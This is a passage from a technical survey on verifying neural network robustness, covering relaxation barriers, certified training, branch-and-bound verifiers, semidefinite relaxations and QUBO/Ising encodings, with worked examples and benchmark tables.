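| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
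| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

(Adversarial training uses images found by an attack, and certified training uses bounds from a relaxation, as explained below.)

Solving the relaxation to optimality tightened the bound but left a large gap. For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the upper bound on the share of unsafe test images fell from 71% to 62%, while the true share is at most 34%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is safe but no method of this kind can prove it.

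Salman and colleagues also measured how large a change each method could rule out, using ten images from each of two collections. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proven safe radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which the PGD attack found an error. For colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The attack may account for some of that gap, since the true radius lies somewhere between the two. But in the robust-error experiment at radius 0.03, most of the gap came from the relaxation, whose figure was at least 4 percentage points from the true value, while the attack's figure of 4.17% was within 1.7 points of it.

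They named three sources of the loss. The first is the excess that each unstable neuron adds. The second is that the relaxation treats the neurons in a layer as if each could take any value in its range regardless of the others. The third is that loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next, so errors build up with depth. Suppose the example's margin were the input to another ReLU. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so that neuron would be stable. The triangle relaxation puts the lower end at −0.5, so it would treat the neuron as unstable and add another excess.

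### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that constrain each neuron's z and h separately. A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints on a group of neurons jointly. In the example, the four corners of the input square give (z1, z2) = (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the possible pairs form a diamond, not a square. On that diamond, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. Adding this constraint raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact.

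Treating the neurons together improves the bound only because it uses the relation between their inputs, z1 and z2. If z1 and z2 could vary independently between −2 and 2, both could reach 2 at once, and the bound would be no better.

Another way past the barrier is to relax each neuron separately but use its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. The constraints of Anderson and colleagues in the previous section do this. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verification algorithms based on such constraints. The faster one uses bound propagation and, in experiments, proved more than the best possible triangle-based method could. Semidefinite relaxations, which a later section covers, can also relate the neurons within a layer.

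### What relaxations can never bound exactly

A relaxation may bound one network more tightly than another that computes the same function, so a poor bound might be due to the particular weights. But Baader and colleagues proved that for some functions, even one as simple as the larger of two numbers, no network makes the relaxation exact.

A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y range from 0 to 1, then x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. The relaxed output can therefore be as high as (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

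Their proof extends this to every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum. Because the network has finitely many neurons, some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood where each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. In that neighbourhood, Baader and colleagues reduce the network to a linear formula plus a single ReLU without loosening the triangle's bounds. These bounds are still inexact for the reduced network, so they must be inexact for the original too. The result is surprising because the maximum never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of any box gives its exact range over that box.

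For functions of one variable, the limits are much weaker. With a suitable network, intervals can be exact for any piecewise-linear function that only rises or only falls, and the triangle can also be exact for any convex one. For several variables, the impossibility result rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region has some ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as one likes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find such a network, and the experiments above suggest that it usually doesn't.

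Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly. Since x ≤ 1, both 0 and x − y are at most 1 − y, so the ReLU's output is at most 1 − y and the network's output is at most 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these relaxations have a barrier of their own. Their example again has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

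v1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

v2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |v1 − 1| + |v2 − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2). It can't produce the point halfway between them, (1, 1), because v1 + v2 is never more than 1 when both are positive. The true minimum output is 1. But a convex relaxation of the first layer must include every point between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and at (1, 1) the output is 0. No set of constraints on this layer can fix that, however many neurons it covers, and multiplying the output weights makes the error as large as one likes.

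Relaxing several layers together solves this example, but Mao and colleagues showed that it doesn't work in general. If a method relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, inserting enough layers that just copy their inputs separates the two parts of the network again. They also found that every piecewise-linear function has some network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly, which isn't true of single-neuron relaxations. But their construction uses the exact minimum and maximum, so it doesn't help to find them. A reliable way to close the gap for a given network is to split the region into cases, as the next section explains.

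### Training networks that are easy to bound

Certified training changes the network until a loose relaxation is good enough. For each training example, it computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over every other label that holds throughout the chosen region. It then adjusts the weights to raise those bounds, whereas ordinary training would raise the margins at the example itself.

Suppose the running example's network became 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1). Its worst margin over the square is still 0.5, and interval propagation now computes this exactly. But the new network ignores x2, so it loses any useful information x2 carried. At (0, 1), for example, the margin changes from 1.5 to 2.5.

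In the table above, the best triangle relaxation at radius 0.1 overstated the certified network's robust error by less than 3 percentage points, compared with at least 27 for the adversarially trained network of the same design. The exact solver also finished on every image for the certified network. That network was more robust, with a true robust error of 14.45% against at least 16.25%, but its error on unaltered images was 4.09% instead of 3.33%. At radius 0.3, the certified network misclassified 39% of unaltered digits, which makes it nearly useless. These networks are tiny, however, and a larger one may lose less accuracy. The 4,804-ReLU digit network in the previous section, which was trained with a relaxation for radius 0.1, misclassified only 1.89% of unaltered images.

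Baader and colleagues report that training with intervals, the loosest of the methods here, has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter ones penalise the network less for behaviour that can't occur. In 2023, all the leading methods were based on intervals. To explain this, they cite Nikola Jovanović and others, who found that tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise. For training to work well, the bound must not jump when the weights change slightly, or be too sensitive to them. According to Jovanović and colleagues, only intervals meet both conditions.

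CROWN's bound on the margin 2.5 + h1 − h2 can jump after a tiny change in the weights. If −l is slightly larger than u for the first neuron, CROWN's fixed rule chooses a slope of 0 and the bound is about 0.5. If the change makes u larger than −l, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to about −0.5. The interval bound would barely move.

However, intervals restrict the network so heavily that its ordinary accuracy suffers. Baader and colleagues leave open whether tighter relaxations would produce more accurate networks if someone solved the optimisation problem. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which can bound a much wider range of functions exactly, but they have not yet tested a practical method.

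## How does branch and bound make the search complete?

When a relaxation gives an inconclusive bound, splitting the problem into cases removes some of the impossible behaviour that made the bound loose, because a neuron whose sign is fixed needs no relaxation. Branch and bound repeats such splits until it has settled every case:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, the specification holds and the search stops.
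2. Otherwise, run the network on an input from the region, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, that input is a counterexample and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and split the region into the inputs that give z ≤ 0 and those that give z ≥ 0. (One can also cut the range of one of the network's inputs in two.)
4. Bound each case and discard it if the bound is positive.
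5. Take one of the remaining cases and repeat from step 2. If no case is left, the specification holds.

The MIP solver described earlier also uses branch and bound, and it solves a linear program for every case. Many current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, use linear bound propagation instead, because it can bound far more cases in the same time.

### Three cases settle the running example

In the running example, bound propagation gives the same limits as the MIP solver's linear programs. For each case, the table shows the linear formula from bound propagation and its lowest value over the square.

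| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| h1 inactive | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| h1 active | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

If h1 is inactive, it equals 0, and the remaining error in h2 is too small to require another split. If h1 is active, it equals z1, but the upper line for h2 still allows h2 = 1 at (1, 1), where the true value is 0. Splitting on h2 in this case removes that error. The three final cases all have a bound of 0.5, so the specification holds.

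### Why the search always ends

Suppose a ReLU network has N unstable neurons in the region. Each split fixes one of them, and the search never splits the same neuron twice in one branch. A branch therefore has at most N splits, and the search has at most 2^N final cases.

In a case where every neuron is fixed, a linear program finds the exact minimum or shows that no input meets all the conditions. The search discards the case if the minimum is positive or no such input exists. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a real input with that activation pattern, so it is a counterexample. The method is complete in exact arithmetic because every branch ends in one of these ways. The search may still need all 2^N cases, so in practice it succeeds only if it can discard most of them early.

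### Carrying the splits into bound propagation

A split on h1 determines which formula the neuron follows and also which inputs belong to the case. The table above uses only the formula. Each bound in it is the lowest value over the whole square, including inputs outside the case. That does no harm there, but it does for the margin 2.5 + h1 − h2 from the previous section, whose true minimum is also 0.5. If h1 is active, the bound is

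1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2,

which is lowest at (−1, −1), where it equals −0.5. But z1 is −2 at that point, so h1 is not active there. In a case with no neurons left to split, an error like this would leave the search stuck.

Before 2021, verifiers commonly used linear programming solvers to take these conditions into account, which was slow. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to include them in bound propagation. In the active case, z1 ≥ 0, so subtracting β·z1 for any β ≥ 0 can't raise the margin. A lower bound on m − β·z1 over the whole square is therefore also a lower bound on m in the active case. Here that gives

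1.5 + (0.5 − β)x1 + (1.5 − β)x2.

With β = 0, the lowest value is still −0.5. Any β from 0.5 to 1.5 raises it to 0.5, which is exact. For the inactive case, the verifier adds β·z1 instead. β is a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes breaking the split's condition, and any non-negative value gives a valid bound. The verifier gives each split its own multiplier and adjusts all of them by gradient steps, together with the slopes of α-CROWN.

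The multipliers also let the search discard combinations that no input can produce. Suppose x1 ranges only from 0.1 to 1. Both neurons are still unstable, but they can't both be inactive, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 0.2. For the case where both are inactive, the method adds β(z1 + z2) to the margin, which raises the bound by at least 0.2β. The bound therefore grows without limit as β increases, so the search can discard the case.

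In a deeper network, the backward pass changes the coefficient of z by β when it reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues as usual. The cases share the same weights and differ only in their slopes, multipliers and fixed neurons, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle them together as one large matrix calculation. The library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single pass, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

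### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some behaviours allowed by the relaxation do not. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN by including such constraints in bound propagation, again through multipliers. In the running example, adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the previous section with a multiplier of 1 makes the bound exact without a split. In a real network, the hard part is finding good cuts, which GCP-CROWN can take from a mixed-integer solver.

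BICCOS, a later method, derives cuts from cases the search has already settled. Suppose the search has proved the specification for all inputs that make neurons 1, 2 and 3 active. If the proof never used the condition on neuron 2, no counterexample can have neurons 1 and 3 both active. In the MIP's binary variables, this is the cut a1 + a3 ≤ 1, which also rules out cases in other parts of the tree.

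*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on standard benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of test cases each method verified and an upper limit on what any method could verify. The last method combines BICCOS with clipping, which is explained below.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
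| Digits, adversarially trained network | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network, mixed training | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, adversarial training | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| Competition set "oval22" | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Competition set "cifar100" | 59.5 | not tested | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |

Cuts help on every benchmark, but the gain varies widely. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, 13.5% of the images remain undecided even with the best combination.

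### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits affects the size of the tree but not the correctness of the result. A poor choice near the top makes the verifier repeat much the same work in both branches. BaBSR, a widely used rule for choosing splits, uses existing bounds to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to make a shortlist of splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds.

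*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends this to two levels of trial splits near the top of the tree. One version counts how many other neurons become stable in each branch. If a split stabilises *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). For the same total, balanced splits score higher, because the search has to finish both branches. A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8.

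The verifier can also use trial splits to prove facts about the whole region. For example, if a neuron's input is positive in both branches of a trial split, it is positive throughout the region, so the verifier never has to split that neuron. The experiments used this only in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. In α,β-CROWN, tightening the bounds on one neuron can loosen the bounds on later ones, because the slopes change.

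With BaBSR, Marabou solved 30 of 235 problems in one benchmark, and lookahead raised this to 47. On networks that classify digits, the number solved barely changed in most settings. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead increased the number of problems solved by one on each of two networks and made no difference to the number solved on the other four. On problems whose proofs required splitting, it made the search about 15 to 24% faster.

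The extra work saves time only on hard problems. It increased the time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds. The gain in Marabou's best benchmark also depends somewhat on the lookahead settings. With other settings, the number of problems solved was usually 36 and sometimes 45 or 47, with no clear pattern.

### Shrinking the region between splits

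For networks with only a few inputs, such as controllers, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the neurons. In the running example, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives bounds of about 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.1, so the specification holds. This took five bound computations, including the first one over the whole square.

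Clip-and-Verify saves some of this work by reusing formulas that the verifier has already computed. The first bound on the margin was 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip off that part of the square and bound only the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. On that strip, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2, and the new bound is 0.1. Since this is positive, the verifier has proved the specification with two bound computations and no split.

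Splits on neurons can shrink the region in the same way. In the strip, making h1 inactive requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so x2 can't be above −0.5. Then x1 − x2 is at least 1, and h2 is stable. Standard verifiers miss such effects because they usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start. Zhou and colleagues report that, for one network with three hidden layers, recomputing these bounds from scratch can take 10 seconds per case, while re-evaluating the stored formulas on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

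There are two kinds of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box using one simple formula per input. Complete clipping bounds each neuron under the linear constraints themselves, which may cut the box diagonally. With a single constraint, this needs only one multiplier. The bound is a piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so the best value lies at zero or where two pieces meet, and sorting those points finds it exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the exact optimum. In a test, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver, and both had average errors below 0.001.

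The number of cases is a poor measure of how long the search takes. On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 seconds to 84 because each case took longer. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 seconds to 2,846. Relaxed clipping, which takes less computation, reduced the time to about 1,170 seconds.

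Clipping helped most clearly on three large control problems that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve in three days without it. On one of them, a quadrotor drone controller, relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after more than a billion cases. Only complete clipping solved a version with a larger region, in 29 hours.

### Smooth activations

One split removes a ReLU's relaxation error, because the function is a straight line on each side of zero. A sigmoid is curved on both sides, so some error remains however often the verifier splits. GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published in 2025, extends branch and bound to such functions. It can split a neuron's range at any point s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s. A smooth curve is almost straight on a narrow range, so two lines can enclose it closely.

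The search is no longer guaranteed to end after at most 2^N cases, since the verifier can split the same neuron any number of times. But the bound in each case approaches the real margin as the ranges shrink. If the true worst margin is positive, every bound eventually becomes positive too. If it is negative, the verifier eventually finds a counterexample by computing the real margin at the input where a bound is lowest. If it is exactly zero, the search may never end. Completeness here means that the verifier can find the worst margin to within any chosen tolerance, provided it keeps splitting all the ranges that affect the bounds. The same holds for a ReLU network if the verifier splits only the inputs.

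Reaching a small tolerance can take far too long. Zhou and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, a type of image network with several smooth operations, and limited the verifier's time on each problem. The verifier proved 59% of the properties without clipping and 61% with it, although no counterexample was known for the rest. Clipping halved the average time of the successful proofs, from 22 seconds to 11.

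### Finding counterexamples in the tree

Lowering the running example's constant to 1.5 made the specification false, but a gradient attack that started at (−0.8, 0) never moved. Branch and bound finds a violation using its first bound, which is now −0.5 − x1 and is lowest at x1 = 1. Running the network at (1, 0) gives a margin of −0.5. The same step works for a constant of 1.99, where random sampling usually fails. The bound covers the whole square, so minimizing it can lead to a distant input even where the gradient is zero.

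In a larger network, the first such input may not be a real violation, because the relaxation error can be larger than the violation. Splitting makes the bounds more accurate, so their lowest points are more likely to be real violations, and it lets an attack restart inside a smaller region. Huan Zhang and colleagues built an attack based on branch and bound in 2022, and α,β-CROWN ran this attack first on every problem in the lookahead experiments.

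E-Globe, a verifier by Li and colleagues, uses the attack for more of the search. It writes each unstable neuron as z = p − q and h = p, where p and q are non-negative and p·q = 0. One of p and q must be zero, so h is exactly max(z, 0) without a binary variable. A nonlinear solver then looks for a low margin under these constraints. Every solution is a real behaviour of the network, within a tiny numerical tolerance, so its margin is an upper limit on the worst margin. β-CROWN provides the lower limits. The search stops when it has proved the sign of the worst margin, or when the two limits are within a user-chosen distance ε.

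The nonlinear solver finds only local minima. Li and colleagues prove that if p and q are never both zero at a solution, then under standard technical conditions no input with the same activation pattern has a lower margin. Inputs with other patterns may still have a lower one. In the running example with the constant 2.5, every input inside the left-hand triangle passes this test with a margin of 2.5, although the true minimum is 0.5, so the lower limits from the tree are still necessary. E-Globe also prioritizes splits in the tree that agree with the activation pattern of the solver's solution.

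On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues report that E-Globe's solver always came very close to the true minimum, with an average error of 0.003 at a radius of 0.03, against 0.204 for PGD. PGD obtained the best upper bound for only 42% of the images, but they count it as failing whenever it finds no counterexample. PGD ran for an average of 0.002 seconds, while E-Globe could take up to about 30 seconds, so a longer attack with many restarts would have been a fairer comparison. The network was also small, with only two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

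Li and colleagues tested the full search on one difficult image, for which a MIP solver needed more than 2,000 seconds. E-Globe was faster, and its advantage grew as they raised ε from 0.01 to 1. But a result within ε doesn't settle whether the specification holds if zero lies between the two limits, as it did after the MIP solver's first step in the running example. Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as incomplete.

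The printed algorithm also appears to contain a misprint. It sets the overall lower bound to the highest lower bound among the cases, which would certify the network as soon as one case was safe. The valid overall bound is the lowest one among all the cases that together cover the region.

### Using several GPUs

A GPU's memory limits the size of the network and the number of cases it can bound at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease this limit by dividing the network's weights between two GPUs. In one version, each GPU performed part of every matrix multiplication, which cut the peak memory for a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid extra communication, this version used interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons. The bounds stayed valid but became far too loose in deeper networks, and they were off by more than 700 for a network with six layers.

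In the other version, the GPUs stored different parts of the weights and assembled each layer's full weights just before using them. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU. For networks with layers of 4,096 or more neurons, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%.

That saving applies to a single bound computation and largely disappeared during branch and bound. With 4,096 cases in a batch, a digit classifier needed 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 on each of two. The weights took up only about 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all the memory held the slopes of α-CROWN, because every case needs its own slope for every unstable neuron. The saving for a medium-sized image network was about 3%. The verifier proved a property of a larger network without branching, because the first bound was already positive.

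Vorobyov and Ilyushin noticed that the early runs, which had suggested that two GPUs were 27 times better, processed different numbers of cases in the two setups. As next steps, they propose dividing the slopes between GPUs and giving each GPU a different part of the input region to make the search faster.

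## What do quadratic encodings offer?

A quadratic constraint can multiply two variables together, so it can describe the bend in the ReLU directly. The encodings so far use only linear constraints and handle the bend with binary variables or case splits. Semidefinite relaxations use quadratic constraints to prove lower limits on the margin, which can be tighter than those from the triangle relaxation. Encodings for Ising solvers turn the verification problem into a quadratic function of bits, and special hardware then searches for its lowest value. That hardware usually can't prove it has found the lowest value, so the encoding alone gives no lower limit.

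### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

A neuron with input z has output h = max(z, 0) exactly when

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h(h − z) = 0

The equation allows only h = 0 and h = z, and the inequalities rule out the wrong one, so the encoding needs no binary variable. If z = 3, for example, h = 0 violates h ≥ z. E-Globe's condition p·q = 0 in the previous section is the same equation, with p = h and q = h − z, but E-Globe uses it only to find low margins.

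In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used these constraints to compute lower limits. For the running example, their method starts from the list (1, x1, x2, h1, h2) and a 5-by-5 matrix that holds the product of every pair of items in the list. Each quadratic constraint is linear in the entries of this matrix. For example, h1(h1 − z1) = 0 becomes h1² = h1·x1 + h1·x2, which relates three matrix entries. The limits on the inputs become x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1.

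The hard part is now the requirement that all the entries be products from a single list, which makes the matrix "rank one". The relaxation replaces this with a weaker requirement, that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the list's entries, when computed from the matrix, can't be negative. The new problem, a semidefinite program, is convex, so a solver can find its optimum. If the solution has rank one, the bound is exact.

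For the running example, one can work out the bound by hand. Since h1(h1 − z1) = 0, (2h1 − z1)² = z1². The square (2h1 − z1 − √2)² can't be negative, and expanding it gives

2h1 − z1 ≤ (z1² + 2)/(2√2).

The same holds for h2. Now add the two inequalities. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2² ≤ 4,

2(h1 + h2) − 2·x1 ≤ 8/(2√2) = 2√2.

So h1 + h2 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the margin is at least 0.086, which is the best bound this relaxation can give. The true minimum is 0.5, but 0.086 is enough to prove the specification, whereas the triangle relaxation gives −0.5. If each input ranges from −r to r, the semidefinite bound proves the specification for r below about 1.04, compared with 0.83 for the triangle relaxation and 1.25 for an exact search.

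The improvement comes from the limit z1² + z2² ≤ 4. The triangle relaxation uses only the separate ranges of z1 and z2, which allow that sum to reach 8. The convex relaxation barrier doesn't apply because the limit constrains the two neurons jointly.

For a single neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the quadratic constraints give h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the triangle's upper line. They can give a looser bound than the triangle when the range is not symmetric about zero. If z ranges from −1 to 3, they allow h to be as large as about 0.87 at z = 0, where the triangle allows at most 0.75. Adding the triangle's upper line as a constraint fixes this.

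Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas added constraints on pairs of neurons in 2019. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so the difference between two neurons' outputs is never larger than the difference between their inputs and never has the opposite sign. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid also have limited slopes, so the method covers them too.

The main drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. For the earlier digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the matrix has 5,589 rows and more than 31 million entries, while the triangle relaxation needs only three constraints per neuron. Researchers have therefore recently tried to get some of the benefit without solving the full program. SDP-CROWN, which Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, derives a linear bound from a semidefinite relaxation and uses it in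 ordinary bound propagation, with one extra parameter per layer. It is designed for regions defined by straight-line distance, where a large change to one input leaves less room for changes to the others.

### From a network to a string of bits

The goal of a QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation) problem is to find the lowest value of a quadratic function whose variables are all 0 or 1. The Ising model in physics is the same problem with variables of −1 and 1, called spins. Ising solvers include quantum annealers, optical machines, ordinary digital chips and software. They all start from some setting of the variables and change it, partly at random, in ways that tend to lower the function's value.

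A verification problem contains real numbers and constraints, and a QUBO allows neither. The usual conversion takes three steps:

1. Write each number in bits. With four bits, x1 can take sixteen evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, which are 2/15 apart.
2. Turn each inequality into an equation. For example, h1 ≥ z1 becomes h1 − z1 − s = 0, where s is a non-negative "slack" with bits of its own.
3. Turn each equation into a penalty. Here one adds P(h1 − z1 − s)² to the margin, with some positive weight P. The penalty is zero only if the equation holds.

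The mixed-integer program for the running example has two binary variables. Its QUBO, with four bits per number, has 42 binary variables: 16 for the inputs and hidden outputs, 24 for six slack variables, and the original two.

The penalty weight matters. Suppose a third bit c has to equal a1·a2, so that c = 1 means both neurons are active. The penalty

P(a1·a2 − 2·a1·c − 2·a2·c + 3c)

is zero when c is correct and at least P when it is wrong. Now fix a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, and let the objective be −2c. The correct value, c = 0, gives a total of 0. The impossible value, c = 1, gives −2 + P. With P = 1 that is −1, so even a perfect solver returns the impossible answer. With P above 2, it returns the correct one.

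Finer steps need a larger penalty weight P. In the 42-bit version, raising h1 one step above its true value lowers the margin by 2/15 and adds a penalty of P(2/15)², so P has to be more than 7.5. With eight bits per number, P has to be more than 127.5. The margin is then only a small part of the total, and hardware with limited precision may not resolve it.

Rounding can also exclude real behaviour. Suppose a neuron computes h = 0.3x, and the encoding represents both h and x in steps of 0.25. At x = 1 the neuron outputs 0.3, but the closest available value is 0.25. The equation can't hold exactly, so the QUBO penalises behaviour that the network does produce. If the worst case is at such a point, the solver may miss it even if it solves the QUBO perfectly.

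*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind E-Globe) sets out what an exact QUBO requires. The bits must be able to represent the worst case and all its slacks exactly, the penalties must be large enough to exclude every invalid setting, and the solver must find the global minimum. An Ising solver does not certify that it has found the global minimum.

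Like the attacks in the first section, it can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, which requires a lower bound from another method.

### Benders decomposition

In *Quantum Robustness Verification*, Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) used Benders decomposition to look for that limit. This method, from 1962, splits a mixed-integer program into two parts and solves them in turn. Solving the first part, the master problem, gives an activation pattern. The second part, the subproblem, is a linear program whose solution gives the lowest margin for that pattern. It also gives a cut, which here is a linear formula that limits the margin from below for every pattern. The master problem is then solved again to find the pattern for which the cuts allow the lowest margin.

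In the running example, suppose the master first picks the pattern with both neurons inactive. The lowest margin for it is 2.5. Since h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h2 ≤ 2·a2, the first cut is

m ≥ 2.5 − 2·a1 − 2·a2.

This allows the lowest margin, −1.5, when both neurons are active, so the master picks that pattern next. The subproblem finds that its lowest margin is really 0.5, and gives a second cut:

m ≥ −3.5 + 2·a1 + 2·a2.

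Together, the cuts set a lower limit on the margin of 2.5 if neither neuron is active and 0.5 for each of the other three patterns. The overall lower limit now equals the lowest margin found, so the minimum is 0.5. Finding it took two linear programs.

The argument works only if the solver finds the master's true minimum. Suppose an Ising solver, run on the master after the first cut, wrongly returns the inactive pattern again. The cut allows a value of 2.5 for that pattern, which equals the lowest margin found so far, so the procedure stops and reports a worst margin of 2.5. If the network's constant were 1.5, the same mistake would produce a reported worst margin of 1.5 when the true one is −0.5, and the procedure would certify a false specification.

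Franco and colleagues used one bit per unstable neuron, plus bits for the master's estimate of the margin and for each cut's slack. They proved the method is sound when both parts are solved exactly. They tested it on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The table shows the share of 100 images certified at the largest radius, 8/255, and the average time. In this experiment, the commercial solver CPLEX solved both parts on a classical computer, and the margin and slacks were kept as real numbers instead of being encoded in bits.

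| Training | Exact MIP | Benders | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81%, 0.13 s | 81%, 1.10 s | 61%, 0.006 s |
| Ordinary | 80%, 0.14 s | 73%, 9.39 s | 24%, 0.006 s |

Benders decomposition proved more than the triangle relaxation but took much longer than the exact method, which proved at least as much.

They then ran the master problem on a D-Wave quantum annealer and checked how often the result was a valid lower limit, meaning at or below the true minimum. For the adversarially trained network, it was valid in 73% of cases at the smallest radius, 1/255, and in 11% at 8/255. With simulated annealing, a software method, the figures were 96% and 17%. Franco and colleagues attribute the decline to stopping after at most fifteen rounds. But if the master problem is solved exactly, its lower limit is valid after any number of rounds, so stopping early should only make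 it looser. Rounding, penalties and the annealer's own errors probably contributed. The team had also changed the problem by removing connections below 5% in strength so that it would fit on the chip.

Two other hardware tests were smaller. D-Wave's hybrid service, which does part of the search classically, nearly closed the gap between the master problem and subproblem within six rounds on ten images at the smallest radius. A run on a 65-qubit IBM machine did not converge on the one image tried. That problem started with about 28 qubits and needed 13 more each round, because every new cut needs its own slack bits. Franco and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and did not expect it to beat classical solvers.

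### Binary networks

Binary neural networks avoid the rounding problem because their weights and activations take only two values, which also saves memory and energy on small devices. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) expressed the search for a counterexample in such a network as a QUBO.

Because the weights are fixed, multiplying a signal by a weight just copies or flips a bit. A neuron then outputs 1 if most of the resulting bits are 1. For three bits q1, q2 and q3, this is the equation

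2y + r = q1 + q2 + q3,

where r is an extra bit. The sum lies between 0 and 3, and y is the first digit of that sum in binary, which is 1 exactly when the sum is 2 or 3. The same trick works for 7, 15 or any other number of inputs that is one less than a power of two. Singh and colleagues minimise the number of flipped pixels, with penalties for breaking the network's equations, exceeding the permitted number of flips, or leaving the label unchanged.

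Singh and colleagues set every penalty weight to 1 because this worked in their tests, but the formula gives reason to doubt that choice. A real counterexample with five flipped pixels has an objective value of 5, while an unaltered image that breaks only the rule that the label must change can have a value as low as 1. The minimum of the QUBO may therefore be invalid even when a counterexample exists. The printed penalty for flipping a bit also lacks a constant of 1, so squaring it, as the method requires, penalises the correct values. These problems don't undermine the counterexamples in the paper, because Singh and colleagues confirmed on the original network that the label changes.

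The first tests used four digit-classifying networks, each with seven hidden neurons and an accuracy between 41% and 66%. The Free Energy Machine, a software program, found a setting that satisfied every constraint for each network. The tests allowed large changes, up to 128 flipped pixels in the full-size images, so counterexamples may have been easy to find.

The hardware test used a still smaller network that distinguishes 0 from 1, and allowed up to 15 flipped pixels. The QUBO had 113 variables and 1,273 constraints.

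| Solver | Constraints satisfied | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu's Digital Annealer | 1,273 | 0.37 s |
| Simulated annealing | 1,273 | 3.56 s |
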